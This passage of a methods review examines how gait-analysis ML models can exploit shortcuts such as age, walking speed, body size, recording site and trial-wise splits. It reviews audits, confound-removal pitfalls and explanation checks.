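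*Bidirectional GaitNet* (2023) describes a model that estimates the condition of a person's muscles from their walk. Its developers can compare the estimates with true values in simulation, but they have no true values for patients. For one patient with an uneven walk, the model attributed the asymmetry to weaker calf muscles on the right. The developers then simulated a standard physical examination using the estimated muscles, and treated a joint as having reached its limit when passive resistance exceeded 20 Nm. A clinician can measure range of motion in the patient, which provides an indirect check on the estimates. The developers warn that real walking may differ from the simulations on which they trained the model.

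### Comparing moment models with mechanics

For models that estimate joint moments, the laws of mechanics provide the answer. If we ignore the foot's own weight and acceleration, the turning effect of the ground reaction force about the ankle is

*M* = *dF*ᵥ + *hF*ₐ.

*F*ᵥ is the vertical force on the foot and *F*ₐ is the forward force. The pressure acts at a point a distance *d* in front of the ankle and *h* below it. With *F*ᵥ = 800 N, *d* = 0.12 m, *F*ₐ = 150 N and *h* = 0.08 m, the moment about the ankle is *F*ᵥ*d* + *F*ₐ*h* = 96 + 12 = 108 Nm. If the baseline is zero force and both distances are fixed, the vertical force should therefore receive eight times as much attribution as the forward force.

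This separates errors in the model from errors in the explanation. Raising the vertical force by 10 N around that time, without moving the center of pressure, should raise the output by 1.2 Nm. If the output rises by only 0.3 Nm, the model has not learned the equation and probably relies on correlated inputs. If the output rises by 1.2 Nm but the map assigns almost no importance to the vertical force, the explanation is wrong.

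The simulated lower-leg prosthesis in *Rapid predictive simulations with complex musculoskeletal models* would allow an even simpler test. Its ankle behaves like a spring with a stiffness of 800 Nm per radian, so the moment depends only on the ankle angle and reaches about 70 Nm at 5°. If a model estimates this moment from all the joint angles and an explanation method attributes part of the estimate to the knee, either the model uses the knee angle as a substitute for the ankle angle or the method gives credit to correlated inputs. Changing only the knee angle and checking whether the estimate changes would distinguish these two cases.

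### When a map contradicts the textbook

Clinicians learn nothing new about the disorder from a map that matches the textbook. A map that contradicts the textbook may be wrong or may show something unknown. Researchers would miss every discovery if they rejected all such maps, but would publish many errors if they accepted them all.

Agreement with known physiology is still useful for testing a method. Before applying the method to a poorly understood disorder, researchers can try it on one with a well-established sign, using the same kind of recordings and model. If the method misses that sign even though the model demonstrably uses it, they shouldn't trust it on the poorly understood disorder. However, a map can match the literature even when the model has mainly learned differences in age or body size.

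Disagreement can have several causes, which call for different tests.

| Possible reason for the disagreement | What would support it |
|---|---|
| The explanation misdescribes the model | Deleting the marked region changes the output no more than deleting a random one |
| One training run found an unusual solution | Models trained again do not use the region |
| The model relies on an artifact of recording or processing | The effect disappears in data from another laboratory |
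| The region is a suppressor | It improves the prediction but has no link to the diagnosis by itself |
| The model separates different classes from those in the textbook | The expected sign appears when the model is trained against healthy controls |
| The disorder has a sign that nobody knew about | The difference recurs in new people, in a region chosen beforehand, and changes when the suspected cause changes |

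A faithful explanation of a wrong prediction should often look strange, because it shows what led the model to the error. This makes it especially easy to mistake for a faulty explanation. In one study, a support vector machine assigned a recording to the wrong prosthetic knee, and the SHAP scores for knee bending in that recording ran against the pattern of the whole group. Aghababa and Andrysek concluded that SHAP had given incorrect importance results, but only a test on the model could show whether the scores were wrong.

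The age study produced a possible discovery, because LRP marked the rise to the first vertical peak in older adults, a region nobody had examined. A follow-up study could choose one measure in advance, such as the average slope over the first 15% of stance, and compare young and older people from a different database who walk at the same speed. Testing one measure instead of 101 points requires no correction for multiple comparisons, so a modest sample could detect a moderate difference. If the difference recurred, researchers could look for its cause, for example by randomly assigning some older adults to leg-strength training and measuring whether the slope changes.

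## Checking whether the model relies on age, walking speed or body size

Patients and healthy volunteers usually differ in more than their diagnosis. In studies of neurological disease, for example, the patients are often older, and older people tend to walk more slowly. Age is then a confounder because it is linked to both the diagnosis and the movement. A model that separates the groups by such a difference has learned a shortcut, a cue that works in one data set but isn't what the researchers wanted to detect.

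A model can distinguish patients from controls through the effects of age, even if the disease does not affect walking. Suppose the patients are 65 years old and the controls are 35, each year of age adds 4 milliseconds to the time a stride takes, and stride times at any given age follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 0.1 seconds. The patients' strides then last 0.12 seconds longer on average, and a model that uses only stride time reaches an AUROC of 0.80.

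Most of the usual tests would miss this problem. A subject-wise split doesn't help, because new people from the same source have the same age gap. An attribution method would correctly identify stride time as important, and deleting stride time would make the predictions much worse. A clinician would also find the explanation plausible, since many diseases slow people down.

People walk more slowly as they age, and slower walking lengthens stride times. If a study compares older patients with younger volunteers, long stride times become associated with the diagnosis. *Effect of gait speed on gait rhythmicity in Parkinson's disease* (2005) provides evidence for the effect of speed. When researchers asked 36 patients and a control group to walk slowly, the patients slowed by 17% and the controls by 15%. In both groups, strides took longer and varied more in duration. A healthy person who walks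 slowly therefore resembles a patient on two common gait measures.

Such imbalances are common. The hip-replacement study had a large age gap, and the GaitRec subset had a higher proportion of men among the patients.

### An audit of 63 people

In *Demographic Shortcuts Account for Most of the Apparent Accuracy*, Wang, Xia and Zhang (2026) examined how much of a model's performance such differences could explain. They used a public database of five-minute walks recorded with force sensors under the feet. It includes patients with Parkinson's disease, Huntington's disease (an inherited disorder that causes involuntary movements) and amyotrophic lateral sclerosis (ALS), which destroys the nerve cells that control muscles.

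| Group | People | Women | Median age | Median speed (m/s) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Healthy | 16 | 14 | 35 | 1.33 |
| Parkinson's disease | 15 | 5 | 68 | 0.98 |
| Huntington's disease | 19 | 13 | 47 | 1.19 |
| ALS | 13 | 3 | 62 | 1.08 |

The researchers calculated 37 features of each person's strides. Nine were averages that depend on walking speed, such as stride time, stance time and cadence (steps per minute). Twelve measured how much the strides varied, ten described rhythm over many strides, and six compared left and right. The researchers tested a random forest on each person after training it on the other 62. Its AUROC, averaged over the four groups, was 0.832. None of 1,000 models trained on shuffled diagnoses did as well.

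Wang and colleagues then trained models without gait data, without the speed-related features, and on people of similar ages.

| Input | People | AUROC | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 37 gait features | 63 | 0.832 | 0.759–0.904 |
| Age, sex, height, weight and body mass index | 63 | 0.812 | 0.739–0.879 |
| 37 gait features adjusted for age and speed | 63 | 0.756 | 0.658–0.848 |
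| 28 gait features, without the speed-related averages | 63 | 0.755 | 0.669–0.836 |
| Age and walking speed | 63 | 0.743 | 0.651–0.822 |
| All 37 gait features, ages matched | 28 | 0.791 | 0.651–0.915 |
| 28 gait features, ages matched | 28 | 0.585 | 0.443–0.715 |

Five body measures that a clinic could take from a registration form did almost as well as five minutes of instrumented walking. The difference was 0.020, with a confidence interval from −0.086 to 0.120, so the gait model could be noticeably better or worse than the body measures. For Parkinson's disease, age alone did better than the gait features, with an AUROC of 0.832 compared with 0.699.

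Two models can perform equally well with different information, so similar scores don't prove that the gait model used body size. The model using body measures identified ALS with an AUROC of 0.935, but age alone reached only 0.566. Much of the model's performance must therefore come from sex, height or weight, which stride times reflect only indirectly. A model given both the body measures and the gait features would show whether gait adds anything, but the paper's main tables don't include one.

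The heights in the database also look wrong. The median height is 1.83 m in the healthy group, even though 14 of its 16 members are women, and 1.92 m among the Parkinson's patients. If such errors differ between the groups, they may have raised the score of the baseline that includes height. The baseline that uses only age and walking speed avoids this problem.

Wang and colleagues selected seven people from each group for the age-matched analysis. The full model still reached an AUROC of 0.791, so differences in age alone can't explain its performance. Matching by age does not remove differences in speed, and without the speed-related averages the AUROC fell to 0.585, which suggests the full model's remaining success depended mostly on how fast people walked.

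With seven people per group, one person can change the result considerably, and both confidence intervals span more than 0.26. Part of the fall to 0.585 may also come from having less training data. When the researchers trained the full model on random subsets, its average AUROC was 0.731 with 25 people and 0.777 with 34. This suggests an AUROC of about 0.75 with 28 people, a loss of about 0.08 without any matching. If the smaller feature set loses as much, its AUROC would fall from 0.755 to about 0.67, which would account for about half of the drop. Wang and colleagues treat the matched result as evidence of the effect's direction, not its size.

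### Explanations that agreed with the textbook

Wang and colleagues also calculated SHAP values, took the 12 features with the highest values for each of the four groups, and compared the direction of each feature's effect with published signs of the disease. The direction could be tested for 41 features and agreed for 37 of them (90%). A reader who saw only this result and the AUROC of 0.832 would probably conclude that the model had learned to recognise the diseases.

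However, the agreement is weak evidence for that conclusion. Long stance times and a low cadence are known signs of ALS, but anyone who walks slowly has them, so a model that had learned only to detect slow walking would have produced similarly plausible explanations. All nine testable features for ALS matched the literature, yet the speed-related averages accounted for 60.2% of the attribution for ALS. Removing those averages lowered the AUROC for ALS from 0.891 to 0.726.

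The four disagreements were equally misleading. All concerned Parkinson's disease. The model treated shorter stride times and a faster cadence as evidence for the disease, although the patients walked more slowly than the healthy group. But the model also had to distinguish Parkinson's patients from ALS patients, who had the longest stride times. The SHAP values may therefore have described the model correctly but disagreed with the textbook signs because those signs came from comparisons with healthy people.

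The shortcut can affect how the model labels an individual. For example, the model labelled one patient with Parkinson's disease as having ALS with a probability of 0.734, its most confident error. The five features that contributed most to the label were stance time (0.962 seconds), cadence (87.7 steps per minute), stride time (1.368 seconds), double-support time (0.554 seconds with both feet on the ground) and swing time (0.407 seconds).

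These five signs contain little more than two measurements, stance time and swing time. Stride time is their sum, cadence is 120 divided by stride time, and in an even walk double-support time is stance time minus swing time. Wang and colleagues conclude that the model misclassified slow walking as ALS. They may be right, but the model without speed-related averages still labelled the patient as having ALS. Its remaining features include stride variability, which also increases at slow speeds, so they could still have carried information about walking speed.

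### What survived, and a second cohort

The result for Huntington's disease was the most robust. Adjusting the features for age and speed lowered its AUROC only from 0.812 to 0.804, while age and speed alone reached 0.642. In the age-matched group, the model without speed-related averages still reached 0.789 for this disease. SHAP attributed the predictions mainly to irregular stride times and a weaker relation between the duration of one stride and those of later strides. Earlier studies had found both in Huntington's disease.

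The evidence is stronger for irregular strides than for the long-term rhythm. The ten rhythm features received 31.4% of the attribution for Huntington's disease, but a model that used only those features had an average AUROC of 0.495 across the four groups. A model without them reached 0.822. The rhythm features may still help identify Huntington's disease, but the overall scores don't show it. The finding also depends on 19 patients from one database.

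Wang and colleagues repeated the audit on 110 people from another database, 63 with Parkinson's disease and 47 without. The two groups had similar median ages (67 and 63 years), but the patients walked more slowly (1.08 metres per second compared with 1.25).

| Input | AUROC, first cohort (four groups) | AUROC, second cohort (two groups) |
|---|---|---|
| All 37 gait features | 0.832 | 0.828 |
| 28 gait features, without the speed-related averages | 0.755 | 0.825 |
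| Age | 0.697 | 0.545 |
| Walking speed | 0.699 | 0.746 |
| Age, sex, height, weight and body mass index | 0.812 | 0.465 |

In the second cohort, age and body size had no predictive value, and walking speed was the strongest simple predictor. The gait model outperformed walking speed by 0.082, but the confidence interval ran from −0.023 to 0.189, so it may have no real advantage. Removing the speed-related averages made almost no difference this time. A researcher who checked only for the first cohort's confounder would have missed the one in the second. The second cohort contained no Huntington's patients, so it cannot independently confirm the Huntington's result.

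### Carrying out the audit

Other researchers can run the same audit in five steps:

1. Train a model on the possible confounders alone, with the same choice of algorithms as the gait model. Then add the gait features and measure the improvement on new people.
2. Remove the part of each gait feature that the confounders predict, and train the gait model again. Estimate this part from the training data only.
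3. Remove whole families of features through which the confounder could act, such as average durations.
4. Repeat the analysis on people matched for the confounder.
5. Test the model on an outside cohort in which the confounder has a different relation to the diagnosis.

The choice of algorithm matters because a weak baseline makes the gait model look better. Wang and colleagues first used a random forest on the five body measures and got an AUROC of 0.751. Switching to logistic regression raised it to 0.812.

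For step 2, the usual method fits a linear regression and keeps what it cannot predict:

*x*′ = *x* − (*a* + *b* × age + *c* × speed).

The researcher estimates the coefficients *a*, *b* and *c* from the people in the training set and applies them unchanged to the test person. *Confound Removal and Normalization in Practice* (2021) compared this with adjusting the whole data set at once when predicting sex from brain scans, with brain size as the confounder. Adjusting the whole data set at once pushed the estimated accuracy close to chance, lower than adjusting within each training fold. This mistake can therefore lead researchers to underestimate a model's accuracy as well as overestimate it.

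Adjusting for a confounder can even add information about it to the features. Suppose the feature is the number of stumbles, which is zero for about nine people in ten and averages 0.10 for women and 0.12 for men. Subtracting each sex's average turns zero into −0.10 for women and −0.12 for men. Among people who never stumbled, a decision tree can now separate the sexes perfectly with a threshold of −0.11, which it couldn't do with the original counts.

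Hamdan, Love and colleagues (2023) demonstrated this effect in *Confound-leakage* by removing an extreme confounder, the correct answer itself, from the features. In data on bank customers, a small decision tree's AUROC rose from 0.75 to 0.98, although the removal should have left the model with less to learn from. When the researchers first shuffled the features to destroy any real information, the AUROC rose from 0.48 to 0.99 after the adjustment. Random forests improved on 7 of 10 data sets. The effect also occurred with weaker confounders, though less often.

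*Pitfalls in using ML to predict cognitive function performance* (2025) reports a probable real-world case of leakage, in which removing sex, age and education slightly improved the predictions. Wang and colleagues used the same risky combination, a linear adjustment followed by a random forest. Their AUROC fell after adjustment, so any leakage was too weak to hide the loss, but the adjusted value of 0.756 could still be somewhat too high. The shuffling test would be an easy way to check for leakage, although Hamdan and colleagues show that it can miss some.

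Removing feature families can also leave some information about a confounder. Wang and colleagues report that all 12 variability features correlated with speed, with a median strength of 0.57, although they initially describe their 28 remaining features as free of information about speed. Also adjusting the 28 features for age and speed lowered the AUROC from 0.755 to 0.703.

When the inputs are whole curves, walking speed also affects their shape, so there may be no separate set of inputs to remove. Training a model to predict age or speed from the curves can show whether they contain this information. Researchers can also test whether the diagnostic model's output is related to the confounder in people with the same diagnosis. Among the 16 healthy people in the first cohort, the model tended to give faster walkers a higher probability of being healthy (correlation 0.64). With so few people,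 this correlation was not significant after correction for multiple tests.

### When slow walking is part of the disease

The main objection to adjusting for speed is that slow walking is often a symptom. If a disease slows people down and this lengthens their stride times, adjusting for speed removes part of the effect that researchers want to detect. *Not always towards the null* (2026) calls this overadjustment bias.

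*Independent Associations of Stroke and Sarcopenia-Related Phenotype with Lower-Limb Strength and Gait* (2026) no longer detected an association between stroke and either gait performance or gait variability after adjusting for walking speed. The study therefore found no further difference between people with and without stroke who walked at the same speed, but this does not show that stroke has no effect on walking.

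In the audit of the 63 walkers, adjustment lowered the AUROC for ALS from 0.891 to 0.815, and here too it may have removed some real signs of disease. The audit shows that the gait model's overall score is not good evidence of anything beyond age, body size and slow walking, but the model may still have detected illness.

Age is a simpler case than walking speed, because these diseases don't change a person's age. When patients and controls differ in age because of how they were recruited, researchers should match the groups on age or adjust for it. Whether to adjust for speed depends on the research question.

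| Question | Treatment of walking speed |
|---|---|
| How does the disease change walking overall? | Don't adjust, because slowing may be part of the effect |
| Do the recordings show anything that a stopwatch would miss? | Adjust, or compare people at the same speed |
| Can the model find patients in a clinic? | Keep speed, but compare the model with speed alone |
| Has a treatment changed the gait pattern, apart from speed? | Compare the same person at the same speed before and after |

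If the model only has to find patients, it can legitimately use slow walking, provided that slow walking also separates patients from the other people who come to the clinic. But if timing the walk with a stopwatch works equally well, the model has no advantage. Speed is a poor basis for telling apart diseases that all slow people down.

Researchers can also deal with speed during the recording. Astephen Wilson (2012), in *Challenges in dealing with walking speed in knee osteoarthritis gait analyses*, describes studies that let people choose their pace, others that recorded them at set speeds, and others that adjusted for speed statistically. Set speeds make the groups comparable, but some patients can't reach them or have to walk unnaturally to do so. Matching patients with slow healthy people creates another problem. A healthy person may walk slowly because of a sore hip, and the comparison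 is then partly between knee osteoarthritis and a sore hip.

*Stance-phase kinematic descriptors differentiate clinical subgroups in women with moderate knee osteoarthritis* (2026) analyses its data both with and without adjustment for speed. Running both analyses is a sensible default when it is unclear how much of patients' slower walking comes from the disease. If a feature matters only without adjustment, a clinician should not interpret it as a sign separate from slow walking.

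### Trials, laboratories and markers

A model can also use signals that come from how researchers collected or divided the data, such as a person's identity when they divide the data by trial. *Quantifying Subject-Identity Variance in Spectral EEG Features* (2026) trained a classifier only to recognise people from recordings of brain activity, then looked up the diagnosis of each person it named. This gave an AUROC of 1 for depression, compared with 0.959 for a model trained on the diagnoses and tested on new people.

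In *Participant-Aware Model Validation for Repeated-Measures Data*, Karbalaie, Abtahi and Häger (2026) measured the effect on movement data. They recorded 623 sideways hops by 72 people who had had knee ligament surgery, and trained models to identify those who feared another injury. Always guessing the more common class would be right for 52% of the hops.

| Model | Accuracy, trials divided at random | Accuracy, people held out |
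|---|---|---|
| Extra trees, a relative of the random forest | 91% | 66% |
| k-nearest neighbours | 91% | 69% |
| Random forest | 85% | 65% |
| AdaBoost | 77% | 64% |
| Logistic regression | 70% | 64% |

The random division favoured flexible models most. For example, the k-nearest-neighbours method labels a hop according to the most similar training hops, which often come from the same person. A researcher relying on the random division would therefore have chosen a complex model over logistic regression for an advantage of about 20 points. That advantage nearly disappears for new people. Even the lower figures for new people may be too high, because Karbalaie and colleagues selected the ten input features once before the test, apparently using the labels of all participants.

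The same problem makes it hard to interpret high accuracies on the database that Wang and colleagues audited. *MobileNetV2 for Multiclass Neurodegenerative Gait Analysis Using Bilateral Ground Reaction Force Images* (Krasteva, Stoyanov and Jekova, 2026) reports that a network assigned 96.4% of gait cycles to the correct group out of four. The training and test data included cycles from the same people, and Krasteva and colleagues say the result does not show how the network would perform on new people. Wang and colleagues' random forest, tested on new people, labelled 38 of 63 correctly (60%). The two studies used different inputs and models, so leakage may not account for the whole difference.

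Krasteva and colleagues also cite work by Zeng and others that reached 98.1% with the test patients kept out of training. This result seriously challenges the view that the database can't support a four-way diagnosis, but it needs the same audit, because separating the patients does not remove the differences in age and body size. The recordings also differ in the amplification of the sensor signal, which Wang and colleagues found to be 1,000 in some files and 3,000 in others. A baseline trained only on this setting would show whether it predicts the diagnosis.

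Recording site can become a shortcut in the same way. In the second cohort, Wang and colleagues could identify from the gait features which of two sites had recorded a person, with an AUROC of 0.949. This did not help with the diagnosis, because both sites had similar proportions of patients. If one site had recorded mostly patients and the other mostly controls, a model could have achieved a high score by recognising the equipment. They had excluded a third site because its recordings were too short to calculate some features. Most of the people with missing features were controls, so filling the gaps with a standard value would have let the model use that value to identify controls.

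In *Subject-Held-Out Evaluation of Deep Ground Reaction Force Estimators Across Two Laboratories*, Santos, Chen and colleagues (2026) measured the effects of trial splitting and a change of laboratory on networks that estimate ground reaction forces and centres of pressure from marker positions. One laboratory had recorded six people walking, running and jumping, and the other had recorded ten people lifting and moving patients. The researchers measured accuracy with *R*², which is negative when a model does worse than always predicting the average.

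When Santos and colleagues tested the networks on new people from the same laboratory, *R*² was between 0.58 and 0.80. Dividing the data by trial instead of by person raised it by 0.04 to 0.19. On the other laboratory's data, every average *R*² was negative. This failure may have several causes, since the laboratories differed in tasks, equipment, marker placement and participants.

Santos and colleagues also audited 40 published force-estimation models. For 21, the developers clearly tested the model on people who were not in the training data. For seven, they either did not separate the two groups or emphasised results for people in the training data. For the other 12, they did not report how they had divided the data. Only five models were tested on measured forces from a second laboratory or data set.

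None of these studies isolates the effect of marker placement. Santos and colleagues suggest recording the same tasks in the same laboratory with a fuller marker set. A simpler precaution for diagnostic studies is to have each assessor place markers on a similar mix of patients and controls. Researchers can then test whether a model can identify the assessor from the joint angles of people it was not trained on, as Wang and colleagues did for the recording site. If it can, a difference between patients and controls may come from the assessors' habits unless each assessor measured both groups.
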